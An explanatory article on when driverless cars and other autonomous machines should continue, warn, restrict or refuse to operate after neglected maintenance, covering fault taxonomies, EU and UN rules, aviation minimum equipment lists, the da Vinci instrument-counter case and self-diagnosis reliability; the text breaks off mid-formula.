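# When an autonomous system should refuse to operate because its owner neglected maintenance

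## Impaired systems and the four ways they can respond

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, delivery drone or automated insulin pump, that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. All such machines need maintenance, because lenses collect dirt, brackets shift and batteries age. If nobody does it on time, the machine often keeps working, but less well.

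Many of these machines also perform self-diagnosis, meaning they test and estimate whether their own parts are working properly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still do the whole job of driving. A car may therefore detect, before it leaves the driveway, that it has missed the upkeep it needs. Its designers must decide in advance whether it will then carry on, warn somebody, limit itself or refuse to operate.

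Driverless cars have recently moved from trials towards ordinary use. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In September, Tesla put dozens of its Cybercabs on the streets of Austin, Texas. The cars have no steering wheels or brake pedals, according to Fortune (2026). A private owner may have to look after a driverless car without the staff that a fleet company can employ.

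### A car with a dirty camera

Suppose a privately owned driverless car has a dirty, slightly misaligned front camera. The car is overdue for calibration, in which a workshop measures where the camera is pointing and corrects the software to match. Its computer is also producing intermittent errors. The owner has ignored two notices from the car about these problems, and he now gets in and asks for a trip. The car has no steering wheel, so he cannot drive it himself.

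Such a car is plausible. Automotive Dive reported that the Californian company Tensor planned to start delivering a self-driving car to private customers in the second half of 2026. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the same car as having self-diagnosis, start-up checks, maintenance management, and wipers and nozzles that clean its sensors. Cleaning does not fix a camera that points the wrong way. If the software does not correct for the misalignment, an error of one degree misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by almost 90 centimetres, which can be the difference between a cyclist at the kerb and one in the lane.

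### Fault, degradation and failure

A *fault* is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A *failure* is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. These are the European Commission's definitions, and its March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, did not change them. *Degradation* lies between the two, when a part still works to some extent but its performance has dropped.

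In the example, the shifted camera mounting is a fault, and the smeared and skewed picture is degradation. If the camera stopped delivering a picture, that would be a failure. The overdue calibration is a gap in the evidence rather than any of these, because nobody has measured whether the camera is still within tolerance.

Dirt on a sensor is hard to classify. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a privately used automated car might have to break off a trip. They list a hardware fault in the sensor system as a driving failure, and sensors that give no reliable information as a limit on the conditions the car can handle. A dirty camera could fit under either heading, and the choice can matter later, when somebody asks whose job it was to keep the camera clean.

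Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, put these distinctions into a form that engineers can apply. They start from a combination of faults, *f*, and ask two things about it. Is the system in a *safe state*, meaning one in which it poses no unreasonable risk? And does it still provide the function it is there for? If the answer to both is yes, they write *o*(*f*) = 1. If the system is safe but has stopped providing its function, *o*(*f*) = 0. In every other case *o*(*f*) = −1. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, which is what one would expect from the system without any fault. Four kinds of behaviour follow:

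- *Fail-operational*: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ. The system has a fault but performs as well as it should, usually because a second part covers for the first.
- *Fail-degraded*: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ. The system performs below par and is still safe. Their example is the limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed.
- *Fail-safe*: *o*(*f*) = 0. The system gives up its function and goes into a defined condition that is safe.
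- *Fail-unsafe*: *o*(*f*) = −1. The system cannot keep itself in a safe state.

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults, not to the whole car. Stolte and colleagues note that automotive engineers regularly assume only one fault occurs at a time, and that one uncovered combination is enough to invalidate a claim about an entire system. An owner who has skipped one service has probably skipped others, so the faults tend to occur together. A manufacturer may have shown that its car can handle a dirty camera and, separately, an intermittent computer error, but not both at once.

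### Owner, operator and manufacturer

The *owner* is the person or body responsible for maintaining the system. The *operator* is whoever is using or supervising it at the time. In the example one man is both, but he might lend the car to his daughter, who has never seen the notices. With a leased car or a taxi, the owner and the operator are usually different. European law uses "operator" more narrowly. The European Commission provides for an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator, who can, for instance, ask the vehicle to stop or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes, but neither may drive it.

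Under the same regulation, the manufacturer must have processes for keeping the driving system safe over its lifetime, and the text specifically mentions sensor wear. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual with maintenance rules and make it available to the owner. So the manufacturer decides what maintenance the car needs and what the car does when that maintenance is late, while the owner has to make sure the work gets done.

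### The four responses

| Response | What it means | What the car in the example would do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The system operates as usual | Drive the trip as though the camera were clean and straight |
| Warn | A message goes to the owner or operator, and the system's functions stay the same | Show a third notice, then drive the trip |
| Restrict | The system operates with limits on speed, power, place, weather or task | Drive only on slow streets, in dry weather and daylight |
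| Refuse | The system declines to start a task, or ends one already begun | Stay parked or, if already under way, stop |

Saying that a car "refuses" is shorthand for the car applying a condition that the manufacturer's engineers wrote months or years earlier. A *lockout* is a refusal to start that lasts until somebody meets a stated condition, such as completing a calibration. An *override* is a permitted way for a person to make the system operate despite a restriction or refusal.

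Three of the four responses match categories used by Stolte and colleagues. Continuing suits faults for which the system is fail-operational, restriction suits those for which it is fail-degraded, and passengers experience fail-safe behaviour as a refusal. A warning has no counterpart in their scheme. It doesn't change the machine, and it lowers the risk of the trip only if a person acts on it. In the example, two warnings have already had no effect.

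A European Commission regulation requires a safe response to a fault that does not significantly compromise performance, and it requires the vehicle to stop when a failure prevents the system from driving. It prescribes no particular response for a car that can still drive, but significantly worse than it should. It does name temporary limits, such as a lower top speed, among the strategies a manufacturer may use. The regulation covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. A private car not limited to such areas or routes would need other rules, and whoever drafted them would face the same question of how a significantly impaired car should respond.

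### Refusing to start and stopping on the way

A car that refuses to leave the driveway is already parked out of traffic, and its passenger is still at home. If a car refuses to continue partway through a trip, it first has to stop somewhere. Two terms from the regulations describe what happens then.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and hours of the day, that a manufacturer designed an automated driving system to work in. For one car it might be the mapped part of a single city, by day or night, without snow. Under European rules, the system should recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. These are all outside the car, and the list doesn't include the car's own upkeep, so on a clear afternoon a car with a filthy camera can be inside its domain and still be unfit to drive there.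 Kröger and Brettin point to proposals for shrinking the domain to match a car's reduced abilities, which is one way to build a restriction.

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot finish its trip. Depending on the situation, the vehicle might, for example, stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot, according to proposed UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. UN drafters have also been changing the name. One proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces a reference to the "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

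The newer name is more accurate, because "minimal" does not mean small. Stolte and colleagues point out that a vehicle in this condition may still exceed the level of risk people accept, in which case it is not in a safe state. Stopping in a motorway lane is a clear example. Under European rules, the car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour takes about eight seconds and 140 metres to stop, with traffic approaching from behind. Stopping on a city street is less dangerous but still carries risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following.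 Under their assumptions, that fallback could count as unsafe.

Resuming operation is also a problem. A European vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause has gone. Unlike rain, a misaligned camera remains a problem until someone with the right equipment fixes it, and Kröger and Brettin found that the regulations don't cover how to remove a defective vehicle from the road. Someone, usually a remote operator, has to choose between leaving the car where it is, sending it back into traffic and having it drive to a better place while impaired, any of which can be dangerous.

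*DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, a blog post on robot cars, uses arithmetic to show why a car might reasonably keep moving in a state in which it should not set out. Suppose a healthy car has one incident every million miles and an impaired one has one every 10,000, making it a hundred times worse. Driving a quarter of a mile in the impaired state, enough to get off the road, then carries the same risk as 25 miles of normal driving, which people accept every day. By the same arithmetic, a ten-mile trip in that state is as risky as a thousand normal miles. The figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true multiplier for the car with the dirty camera, but they show that the same impairment can justify different responses depending on where the car is when its software detects it.

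### Why the question is hard

The car's self-diagnosis may be wrong. A *false alarm* is a report of an impairment that doesn't exist or doesn't matter, and a *missed fault* is a real impairment that goes unreported. In the example, there is reason to doubt the diagnosis because the computer that runs it is itself producing errors. Those errors might reflect a real impairment, or they might come from a loose connector that has no effect on driving. Testing is needed to establish how far such reports can be trusted. The owner may have ignored two notices because no problem had followed earlier ones.

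Refusing to operate can also hurt people. In 2017 Michael Richardson, a reader of the blog post, worried about cars that drop into a degraded mode for no good reason. He wrote that waiting at the roadside for a replacement might be fine on a Thursday commute, but not if the car is your ride out of New Orleans (he presumably had a hurricane in mind). The engineering vocabulary makes this harm easy to overlook. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state by the risk the system itself poses, and a parked car poses almost none. By that definition, refusing to start will nearly always look safe, even if it strands someone who needs to leave. The omission would be obvious with an insulin pump, because stopping the pump endangers its user.

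Neglected maintenance can also endanger people who had no part in it. A pedestrian on a crossing cannot tell that an approaching car's camera is misaligned, and the owner can accept that risk only for himself. The European Commission's rules for emergency manoeuvres forbid putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. Refusing to operate can also affect someone who is not at fault. If the owner's daughter has borrowed the car, she may be stranded because her father never booked a service.

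## Deciding what counts as neglected maintenance

A car's software can track the date, count trips and measure how sharp a camera's picture is. Neglect is harder to detect because it involves judging that the owner should have had some work done and had the chance, but didn't. A designer who wants a rule about neglect has to pick something measurable to stand in for it, and any measure will misclassify some cases.

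### Time, uses and measured condition

The simplest trigger is the time since the last service. A calendar limit suits parts that age even when unused, such as seals, adhesives and backup batteries, and parts whose faults stay hidden until a person inspects them. But it treats all cars of the same age alike, although a camera on a car parked by the sea gets far more salt and sun than one in an inland garage. Fleck, May and colleagues (2021) warn in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis* that each vehicle's own exposure makes its behaviour unpredictable, and that some kinds of sensor wear go well beyond the stresses manufacturers were then testing for. A 12-month interval will therefore be too long for some cars and needlessly short for others.

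It is also unclear how a manufacturer should arrive at 12 months. Karl Obermaier of the certification company TÜV Rheinland said he worried most about how sensors would work after two or three years on the road, according to Automotive News Europe's *Sensor failure a looming risk for AVs, ANE Congress panelists warn* (2020). On the same panel, Mircea Gradu of the sensor supplier Velodyne Lidar said that a fleet company can inspect and correct its cars in a way that a manufacturer selling to consumers can't. An interval that works for a fleet may therefore be too long for a privately owned car.

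Counting uses works better for parts that wear out through work. Kilometres are a reasonable guide to the state of a wheel bearing, and charging cycles to the state of a battery. A count doesn't include ageing while a machine stands idle, and it usually doesn't reflect how hard each use was. If the system counts trips, a drive to the shops counts the same as a drive over a mountain pass in sleet. Designers can weight the count by hours, load or weather, but owners will find the more complicated rule harder to predict.

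Measured condition is the trigger closest to what matters for safety. If the car finds that its front camera disagrees with its other sensors by one degree, the camera needs attention even if no service is due. This catches damage that a calendar would miss, such as a knock to the camera an hour after a service. It misses anything the car can't measure, and it depends on the car's self-diagnosis being right. It can also leave the owner little time to prepare, because a measured limit may take effect overnight, while he can book a calibration weeks before a calendar limit expires.

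One compromise is to let good measurements excuse a late service. This is reasonable if the measurements cover every fault the service is meant to find. Otherwise, the missed service leaves some faults unchecked, and safety engineers can calculate the size of that gap.

### What a missed inspection does to the odds

For example, a car may have a backup brake that acts only if the main brake fails. The car's self-tests find some of the backup brake's possible faults, and only an inspection finds the rest. Dangerous faults that the self-tests miss occur at a rate of *λ* per hour, and inspections are *T* hours apart.

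Suppose the brake was in order at its last inspection. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed without anyone noticing is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is very close to *λt* as long as the result is small. The chance starts at zero and climbs in nearly a straight line until the next inspection, when it reaches *λT*. Its average over the whole interval is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT* / 2

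"On demand" means when the car needs the backup brake. With one undetected failure per million hours and an inspection every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0044, or one in 230. If the owner goes three years without an inspection, it is about 0.013, or one in 76. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades rarely used protective systems by this number. Safety integrity level 2 requires an average from 0.001 up to 0.01, and the less demanding level 1 allows from 0.01 up to 0.1. The brake drops from level 2 to level 1 once the interval passes 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months, even though no self-test has reported a fault and there may not be one.

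The formula assumes a constant failure rate and an inspection that finds every fault. Ageing parts tend to fail more often, so the real figure after three years could well be worse. The formula also applies only to parts that the car seldom needs. A front camera works continuously, so engineers rate it by its dangerous failures per hour. Carmakers also have their own scale of integrity levels. For a car, the useful result is that tripling the inspection interval roughly triples the chance of a hidden fault.

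Better self-tests can offset late maintenance. If they caught nine in ten of the faults that now go undetected, *λ* would fall to a tenth of its current value, and a three-year interval would give an average of 0.0013, which is back in level 2. A manufacturer that expects private owners to be late can spend money on self-tests rather than rely on a strict maintenance schedule.

### Protecting people and pressing the owner

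Two identical cars each have a front camera that points one degree off. One owner has skipped calibration for 18 months. The other had his camera calibrated last week, but a van reversed into his car last night. Both cars will misjudge a cyclist's position by the same distance. If the purpose of refusing to operate is to protect people from an impaired machine, either both cars should refuse or neither should.

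A refusal can also pressure the owner into doing the maintenance. Some diesel engines already work this way, losing power when the exhaust-cleaning fluid runs out even though they could run normally without it. A rule that stops a car with an overdue calibration but lets a car that has been hit by a van drive off serves the same purpose, whatever reason the manual gives.

Neglect makes a refusal less unfair, because an owner who skipped calibration had months to arrange it or find another way to travel, unlike one whose car was fine yesterday. It also affects who should pay for the tow and the lost trip. Refusing gives owners a reason to act on notices, since an owner who finds that the car always drives after the third notice has little reason to act on the fourth. Neglect also makes a hidden fault more likely, because whoever skipped the calibration may also have skipped the brake inspection.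 Only the chance of a hidden fault affects how dangerous today's trip is. The other considerations are reasons to send notices earlier or bill the owner, but they are weak reasons to stop a car that is safe to drive.

There is still a case for using refusal to press owners to maintain their cars. Warnings often fail, the pedestrians who bear part of the risk have no say, and an owner who acts early may never have a dangerous car. But the pressure may fall on someone borrowing the car, such as the owner's daughter. A manufacturer worried about liability might also set its limits to protect itself in court. Sources at Audi told Automotive News Europe that the company had become less keen to activate automated driving in its A8 saloon, partly because lawyers warned that it could be liable for failures caused by customers' negligence.

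One way to judge a maintenance rule is to ask what would end the refusal. If the car drives again as soon as its measurements are back within tolerance, the rule is probably there for protection. If the car stays off the road until the manufacturer's own workshop makes an entry that nobody else can make, and charges for it, someone should ask for evidence that the rule improves safety.

Maintenance should count as neglected only if the manufacturer specified the task and its trigger in advance, and the owner received a notice and could get the parts and a workshop appointment. A stated grace period must also have passed without anybody doing the work. For example, an owner whose system's camera was hit by a van this morning has not yet neglected maintenance, but he will have if he ignores the notices for a month.

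### Aviation's lists of permitted faults

Airlines have worked for decades with rules on what may be broken at departure. In the United States, everything that bears on an aircraft's airworthiness has to work unless it appears on the airline's minimum equipment list, a document approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines write and use these lists. (The FAA calls the airline the "operator", but in the terms used here it is the owner.)

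A board of FAA specialists starts from the manufacturer's proposal and draws up a master list of the equipment each type of aircraft may fly without. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. Anyone who wants to add an item has to explain what happens if the aircraft flies without it, how much extra work that gives the crew, and what the next most critical failure would be.

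An aircraft's list of equipment that may be inoperative in flight can never include obvious essentials such as wings, engines and landing gear. The US federal regulation, as published online in the eCFR, also excludes equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safety in all operating conditions. It excludes parts that a safety order requires to be working, too, unless the order allows an exception.

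An aircraft may leave with a listed item broken only under stated conditions. These can limit it to flights that don't need the item. For example, it can leave with broken de-icing equipment if it will not meet ice, with a broken landing light if it will not fly at night, or without working distance-measuring equipment if it stays below about 24,000 feet.

The list also sets a time limit for the repair:

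| Repair category | Time allowed, not counting the day of discovery |
|---|---|
| A | An interval stated separately for each item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

If a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. The airline may extend a category B or C limit once, by no more than its original length, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's agreement, and the FAA can take away the privilege of extending limits from an airline that abuses it.

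So the aircraft may fly on 29 January but not on 30 January, even though the broken part has not got worse. In this case, the deadline that puts pressure on the airline also protects passengers, because each extra day with one part broken is another day on which a second can fail. The regulator that approves the limits doesn't sell spare parts, so it doesn't profit when the airline buys one.

Several details would carry over to cars. The FAA counts a part as inoperative if it doesn't work *consistently* within its limits, so the computer with intermittent errors would count as broken even while it was working. The lists apply only until the pilot applies power for take-off. After that, the crew follow the flight manual, and the airline must deal with the fault before the next departure. The same distinction applies between a car in the driveway and one already in traffic.

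Minimum equipment lists are weakest at handling combinations of faults. An entry can require some other item to be working, but beyond that the FAA mostly asks airline staff to be aware of how several broken items might affect each other. Airlines have dispatchers and mechanics who can work this out, but private car owners don't, so the manufacturer has to write the dangerous combinations into the car's software in advance. Aviation rules are looser for some private flyers. According to the business aviation association NBAA, certain small aircraft without turbine engines may fly with inoperative equipment and no minimum equipment list.

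### The use counters on da Vinci instruments

A surgeon controls the arms of the da Vinci, a surgical robot made by the American company Intuitive, throughout an operation, so it is not autonomous. But its instruments have a lockout that is a plain example of one triggered by a count. Judge Lucy Koh described the mechanism in a ruling for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2026).

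Intuitive fits each EndoWrist instrument with a counter that typically starts at ten. The counter drops by one each time somebody activates the instrument, however long or demanding the use. When the counter reaches zero, the instrument stops working, whatever its condition.

Intuitive says it uses the counter because of engineering limits and patient safety. It tested the instruments for safety only up to the set number of uses, so an eleventh use would go beyond its evidence. After winning at trial in January 2025, Intuitive said the judgment recognised the central role of its commitment to patient safety, including the testing and validation of its instruments. The safety argument has some force, because a worn instrument may fail inside a patient and hospital staff may be unable to see the wear beforehand.

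Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair business, says the limit serves sales. In its opening brief on appeal, SIS (2026) argued that Intuitive had based its business plan from the outset on high prices for limited-use instruments. The trial evidence that Koh set out supports this. One of Intuitive's founding documents described "a business model based on recurring revenue" rather than revenue from selling the robots. Intuitive's marketing department chose the target number of uses, and the safety tests then went up to that number. Testing stopped at ten uses, but the instruments may last well beyond that.

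Another company, Rebotix, had found a way to reset the counter. It tested a representative sample of instruments through 29 uses, and a smaller sample through more than 50, and reported no material degradation. From June 2019, SIS sold the reset, along with inspection and repair, for 40% less than the price of a new instrument. SIS served about six hospitals for about six months, and there was no evidence of harm to patients.

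This is decent evidence that ten is conservative, but it doesn't show what higher number would be safe. Rebotix stood to gain from a good result, and small samples can miss rare failures. If 30 instruments all passed, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten. Six months at six hospitals is also a short trial for detecting a harm that might occur once in thousands of operations.

Intuitive warned the hospitals in writing that using instruments beyond their programmed number of uses was a material breach of contract, and that it might stop servicing their robots. All of SIS's customers then stopped using the repair service. SIS sued in 2021 under antitrust law, alleging that Intuitive had used its dominance in surgical robots to force hospitals to buy new instruments from it. After a three-week trial, the judge decided to tell the jury that SIS had to prove several extra points,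 including that hospitals did not generally know about the restrictions when they bought their robots. SIS had offered no evidence on those points and accepted judgment against it.

On 13 August 2026, the appeals court reversed that judgment and sent the case back. Koh reasoned that what buyers knew matters only if they could have bought something else, and SIS had presented evidence that Intuitive held more than 99% of the market for this kind of robot. By the same reasoning, prior notice of a lockout in the manual does little to protect a buyer who has no other machine to choose.

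The court expressly took no view on whether Intuitive's controls were good for patients, and the company's settlement with hospitals doesn't answer that question either. Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit* reports that Intuitive has agreed to pay $450 million, subject to a judge's approval, to settle a class action over the servicing of its robots. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the charge appeared in the company's October results.

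A carmaker that wants a use limit can avoid much of this dispute. It can publish whether parts began to fail at that limit or testing only ended there. It can also bar the people who sell the replacement from choosing the limit, and extend the limit when an inspection supports it, much as an airline can extend a repair deadline under the FAA's supervision.

### A component table for the car with the dirty camera

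A designer could write a similar list for the car in the running example. The limits below are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to derive them from tests. The only purpose of the grace periods is to define when a delay becomes neglect. They don't permit the car to drive in the meantime, because it can be too impaired to drive before its owner has neglected anything.

| Component | Trigger | What the trigger misses | Neglect begins when | The car in the example |
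|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera lens | Condition: picture contrast after an automatic wash | A thin film that matters only in low sun | The lens is still dirty 3 days after a notice | Neglected, if the 3 days have passed |
| Front camera alignment | Time: 12 months since calibration. Condition: disagreement with other sensors | A knock that shifts several sensors together | Nobody has calibrated the camera 10 days after a notice | Neglected, if the 10 days have passed |
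| Driving computer | Condition: errors per hour of driving | Errors that the same computer fails to log | The owner has not brought the car in 3 days after a notice | The fault may be bad luck, but ignoring the notices is neglect |
| Camera and computer together | Condition: both faults present at once | Interactions that nobody has tested | The shorter of the two grace periods ends | Neglected, if the 3 days have passed |
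| Lens-washing pump | Uses: 20,000 washes | Ageing in a car that rarely moves | Nobody has replaced the pump 30 days after a notice | Depends on the count |
| Backup brake | Time: 12 months since inspection | A fault that starts the day after an inspection | The inspection is 30 days overdue, despite a notice | Depends on the service record |

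## Judging whether the self-diagnosis can be trusted

A limit based on the car's measured condition is only as reliable as the measurements. Engineers can usually reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, so an assessor needs to know how often each check makes each error and whether several checks are likely to be wrong at once.

### How a car checks its own parts

Power-on tests run before the car moves. The computer switches a part on and off, or sends it a known signal, and compares the response with the expected one. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) describes one for electric power steering, in which a relay can cut the power if the motor starts to steer by itself. Nobody would notice a relay stuck closed until the car needed it to open, so the car tests it at every start. The relay may still have a fault that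 the test can't detect, or it may fail a minute after passing. The paper's example is based on an average of one start an hour. A robotaxi that runs all day without restarting would go much longer between tests, and a defibrillator on a wall has to test itself without anybody switching it on.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with something it ought to agree with. The simplest compare it with physical limits. Systems Synapse, an engineering blog, gives the example of a sensor reporting −50°C inside an engine compartment. A stronger check compares two measurements of the same thing, such as the camera's and the radar's measurements of the distance to the car in front. If they disagree, something is wrong, but two sensors alone aren't enough to identify which is at fault. Adding a third sensor makes this possible, provided it doesn't share the problem.

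Carmakers can detect dirt on a lens with a classifier, an image-recognition program trained on pictures from clean and dirty cameras. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared nine programs that sort each part of a picture into clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best was about 94% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how often a car would notice a dirty lens. Dirt covered roughly 60% of the image area in the study's data, far more than on an ordinary drive, and a program can get 94% of a picture right while misjudging the patch that contains a cyclist.

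Beránek and colleagues also found that the standard public collection put frames from the same scene into both the training set and the test set, which makes a program seem more accurate than it is, so they divided the pictures again. Of 5,000 pictures, 685 had plainly wrong labels, and about 1,375 had labels that were inconsistent with those on similar scenes. The people who labelled them often disagreed about where "transparent" ended and "semi-transparent" began, and a carmaker might well want to set its limit for refusing to drive near that boundary.

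A detector that rarely raises an alarm can also give a false sense of security. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a program that detects when a camera has been covered or tampered with. In one set of 4,106 clips, it flagged 25. The researchers then examined 69 of the clips that raised no alarm and found two that should have. If those 69 were typical, the program missed about 118 cases, nearly five times as many as it flagged. The audit was too small to establish that number, but it revealed missed cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

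Calibration monitoring detects when a camera points the wrong way. When a car drives straight ahead, everything in the picture seems to flow outwards from a single point, which marks the direction of travel. If the camera has turned by one degree, the point moves by one degree, and software can measure the shift over many frames. It can also check whether the edges of a lorry in the camera picture line up with those in the laser scanner's data. The first method works only when the car is moving, so if the camera is knocked overnight, the car can't use this method in the driveway, where refusing to drive would be least dangerous. The car could instead compare its view of the garage door with yesterday's, or start the trip at walking pace until it has enough frames.

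The computer needs checks of its own. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions, and a circuit signals an error if their results differ. Doubling the hardware is expensive, so designers usually use lockstep only in small safety processors, not in the large chips that run neural networks. Memory error correction stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The usual kind can repair one wrong bit and detect two.

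The circuit that corrects memory errors can also have faults. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, a presentation on chip design, examined one such circuit. The diagnosis covered 40% of the hidden faults in one part of the circuit when it reported only double errors, and 89.5% when it also reported the single errors it had corrected. It therefore makes sense for a car to log corrected errors, even though they did no harm.

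### Diagnostic coverage and its targets

*Diagnostic coverage* is the percentage of a part's faults, weighted by how often they occur, that a check can detect and keep from causing harm. It is a central measure in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

The power steering example shows how engineers use it. The chip that drives the steering motor has a dangerous fault at a rate of 28 per billion hours. A plausibility check compares the current the motor draws with the current it should draw, and opens the relay if the figure is absurdly high. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* puts the coverage of this check at 90%, so the rate that gets past it is:

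28 × (1 − 0.90) = 2.8 faults per billion hours

The remaining 25.2 are dangerous only if the check has already broken when the fault occurs, so the car also tests the relay.

ISO 26262 sorts safety functions into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A for the least demanding to D for the most. It sets no numerical hardware targets for level A. For the others, it gives these:

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
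|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours | under 100 | under 100 | under 10 |

*Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes the single-point fault metric as the percentage of possible single defects that the system can tolerate, weighted by how likely each one is. The latent fault metric covers faults that are harmless alone but disable a backup or a check, like the stuck relay. At ASIL B, the failure-rate target is only a recommendation.

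A carmaker that quotes 99% coverage may still have a car that can't detect a dirty camera, because the metrics cover only random hardware faults. Mud on a working camera isn't a hardware fault, so it isn't counted, and neither are software errors. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but can't handle the conditions. Coverage also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that raised an alarm every morning would have 100% coverage.

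The coverage percentages often come from reference tables. The 90% for the steering check, for example, is an estimate based on an annex to the standard, not a measurement of that circuit. Coverage is harder to establish for driving computers. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that they are several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car electronics, which makes many of the standard's detailed techniques very burdensome or impossible to apply. An assessor should ask which parts of a coverage figure came from injecting faults and counting how many were detected, and which came from judgement.

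### Processors that return wrong answers without an error

Sometimes a processor miscalculates and keeps running without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta (2025) attributes it mostly to silicon defects and notes that it can go unnoticed for long periods unless the results are far off. The best measurements come from data centres, where companies run enough chips to see rare faults.

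*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. Under test programs, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about every 1,200 hours, which would be roughly once every three years in a car that drives for an hour a day. Most such errors would probably be harmless, since a neural network can tolerate a small error in one of millions of numbers and the next camera frame arrives within a fraction of a second. But the defect remains in the car and will produce more errors.

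A power-on test is unlikely to find such a chip. Google tested its machines for a few days before giving them any work, and this caught only 12% of the defective ones. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, found that short tests do so badly because, on the worst chips, the same instruction with the same inputs can give different answers depending on what the chip has just been doing. They therefore inserted a second copy of many instructions into ordinary programs and compared the results. On more than 3,000 servers that were suspect or known to be defective, this caught 39% more of the defective ones than the programs' existing checks did. Of the 100 defective servers they detected, only one produced errors when they tested single instructions in isolation.

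Whether this is a maintenance problem depends on whether chips wear out or start out defective, and the evidence is mixed. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including many that show up early in a chip's life, rather than aging. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in the graphics processors (GPUs) that the Chinese company ByteDance uses to train AI models. Of 23 defective GPUs, a quarter failed before deployment, but 40% developed the problem around a year later, and the errors usually became more frequent. The vendor's analysis suggested that long periods of heavy computation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. The sample is small, but the late failures are hard to explain as manufacturing defects.

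A GPU that works around the clock runs for 8,760 hours in a year. The steering example above assumes that a car is used for 9,500 hours over its life. Going by hours alone, a private car would reach the point where ByteDance's late failures appeared only when it was nearly ready for scrap, while a robotaxi driving 20 hours a day would reach it in about 15 months. Heat and vibration could cause these failures sooner in either car, and Zheng and colleagues expect the timing to vary with cooling and maintenance policy. It therefore makes more sense to limit the computer's operating hours than its age, and the car should notify its owner when the cooling system is blocked.

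The car's other health readings might not help either. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and detected 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The faulty GPUs had temperatures, clock speeds and status registers that looked just like those of healthy ones, and the count of memory errors was unrelated to the wrong answers. The researchers also ran the vendor's own diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, which took hours and found two.

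One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every test after a restart, but the fault came back a month later. When Google returned faulty chips to their manufacturers, the manufacturers couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of cases. So for the car with intermittent computer errors, neither a restart nor a clean result from the workshop is strong evidence that the computer is working properly.

It works better to check the calculations that the computer is actually doing. Lei and colleagues use a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Suppose the chip multiplies matrix *A* by matrix *B*. Adding up each row of the answer should give the same numbers as adding up each row of *B* first and then multiplying by *A*:

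(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

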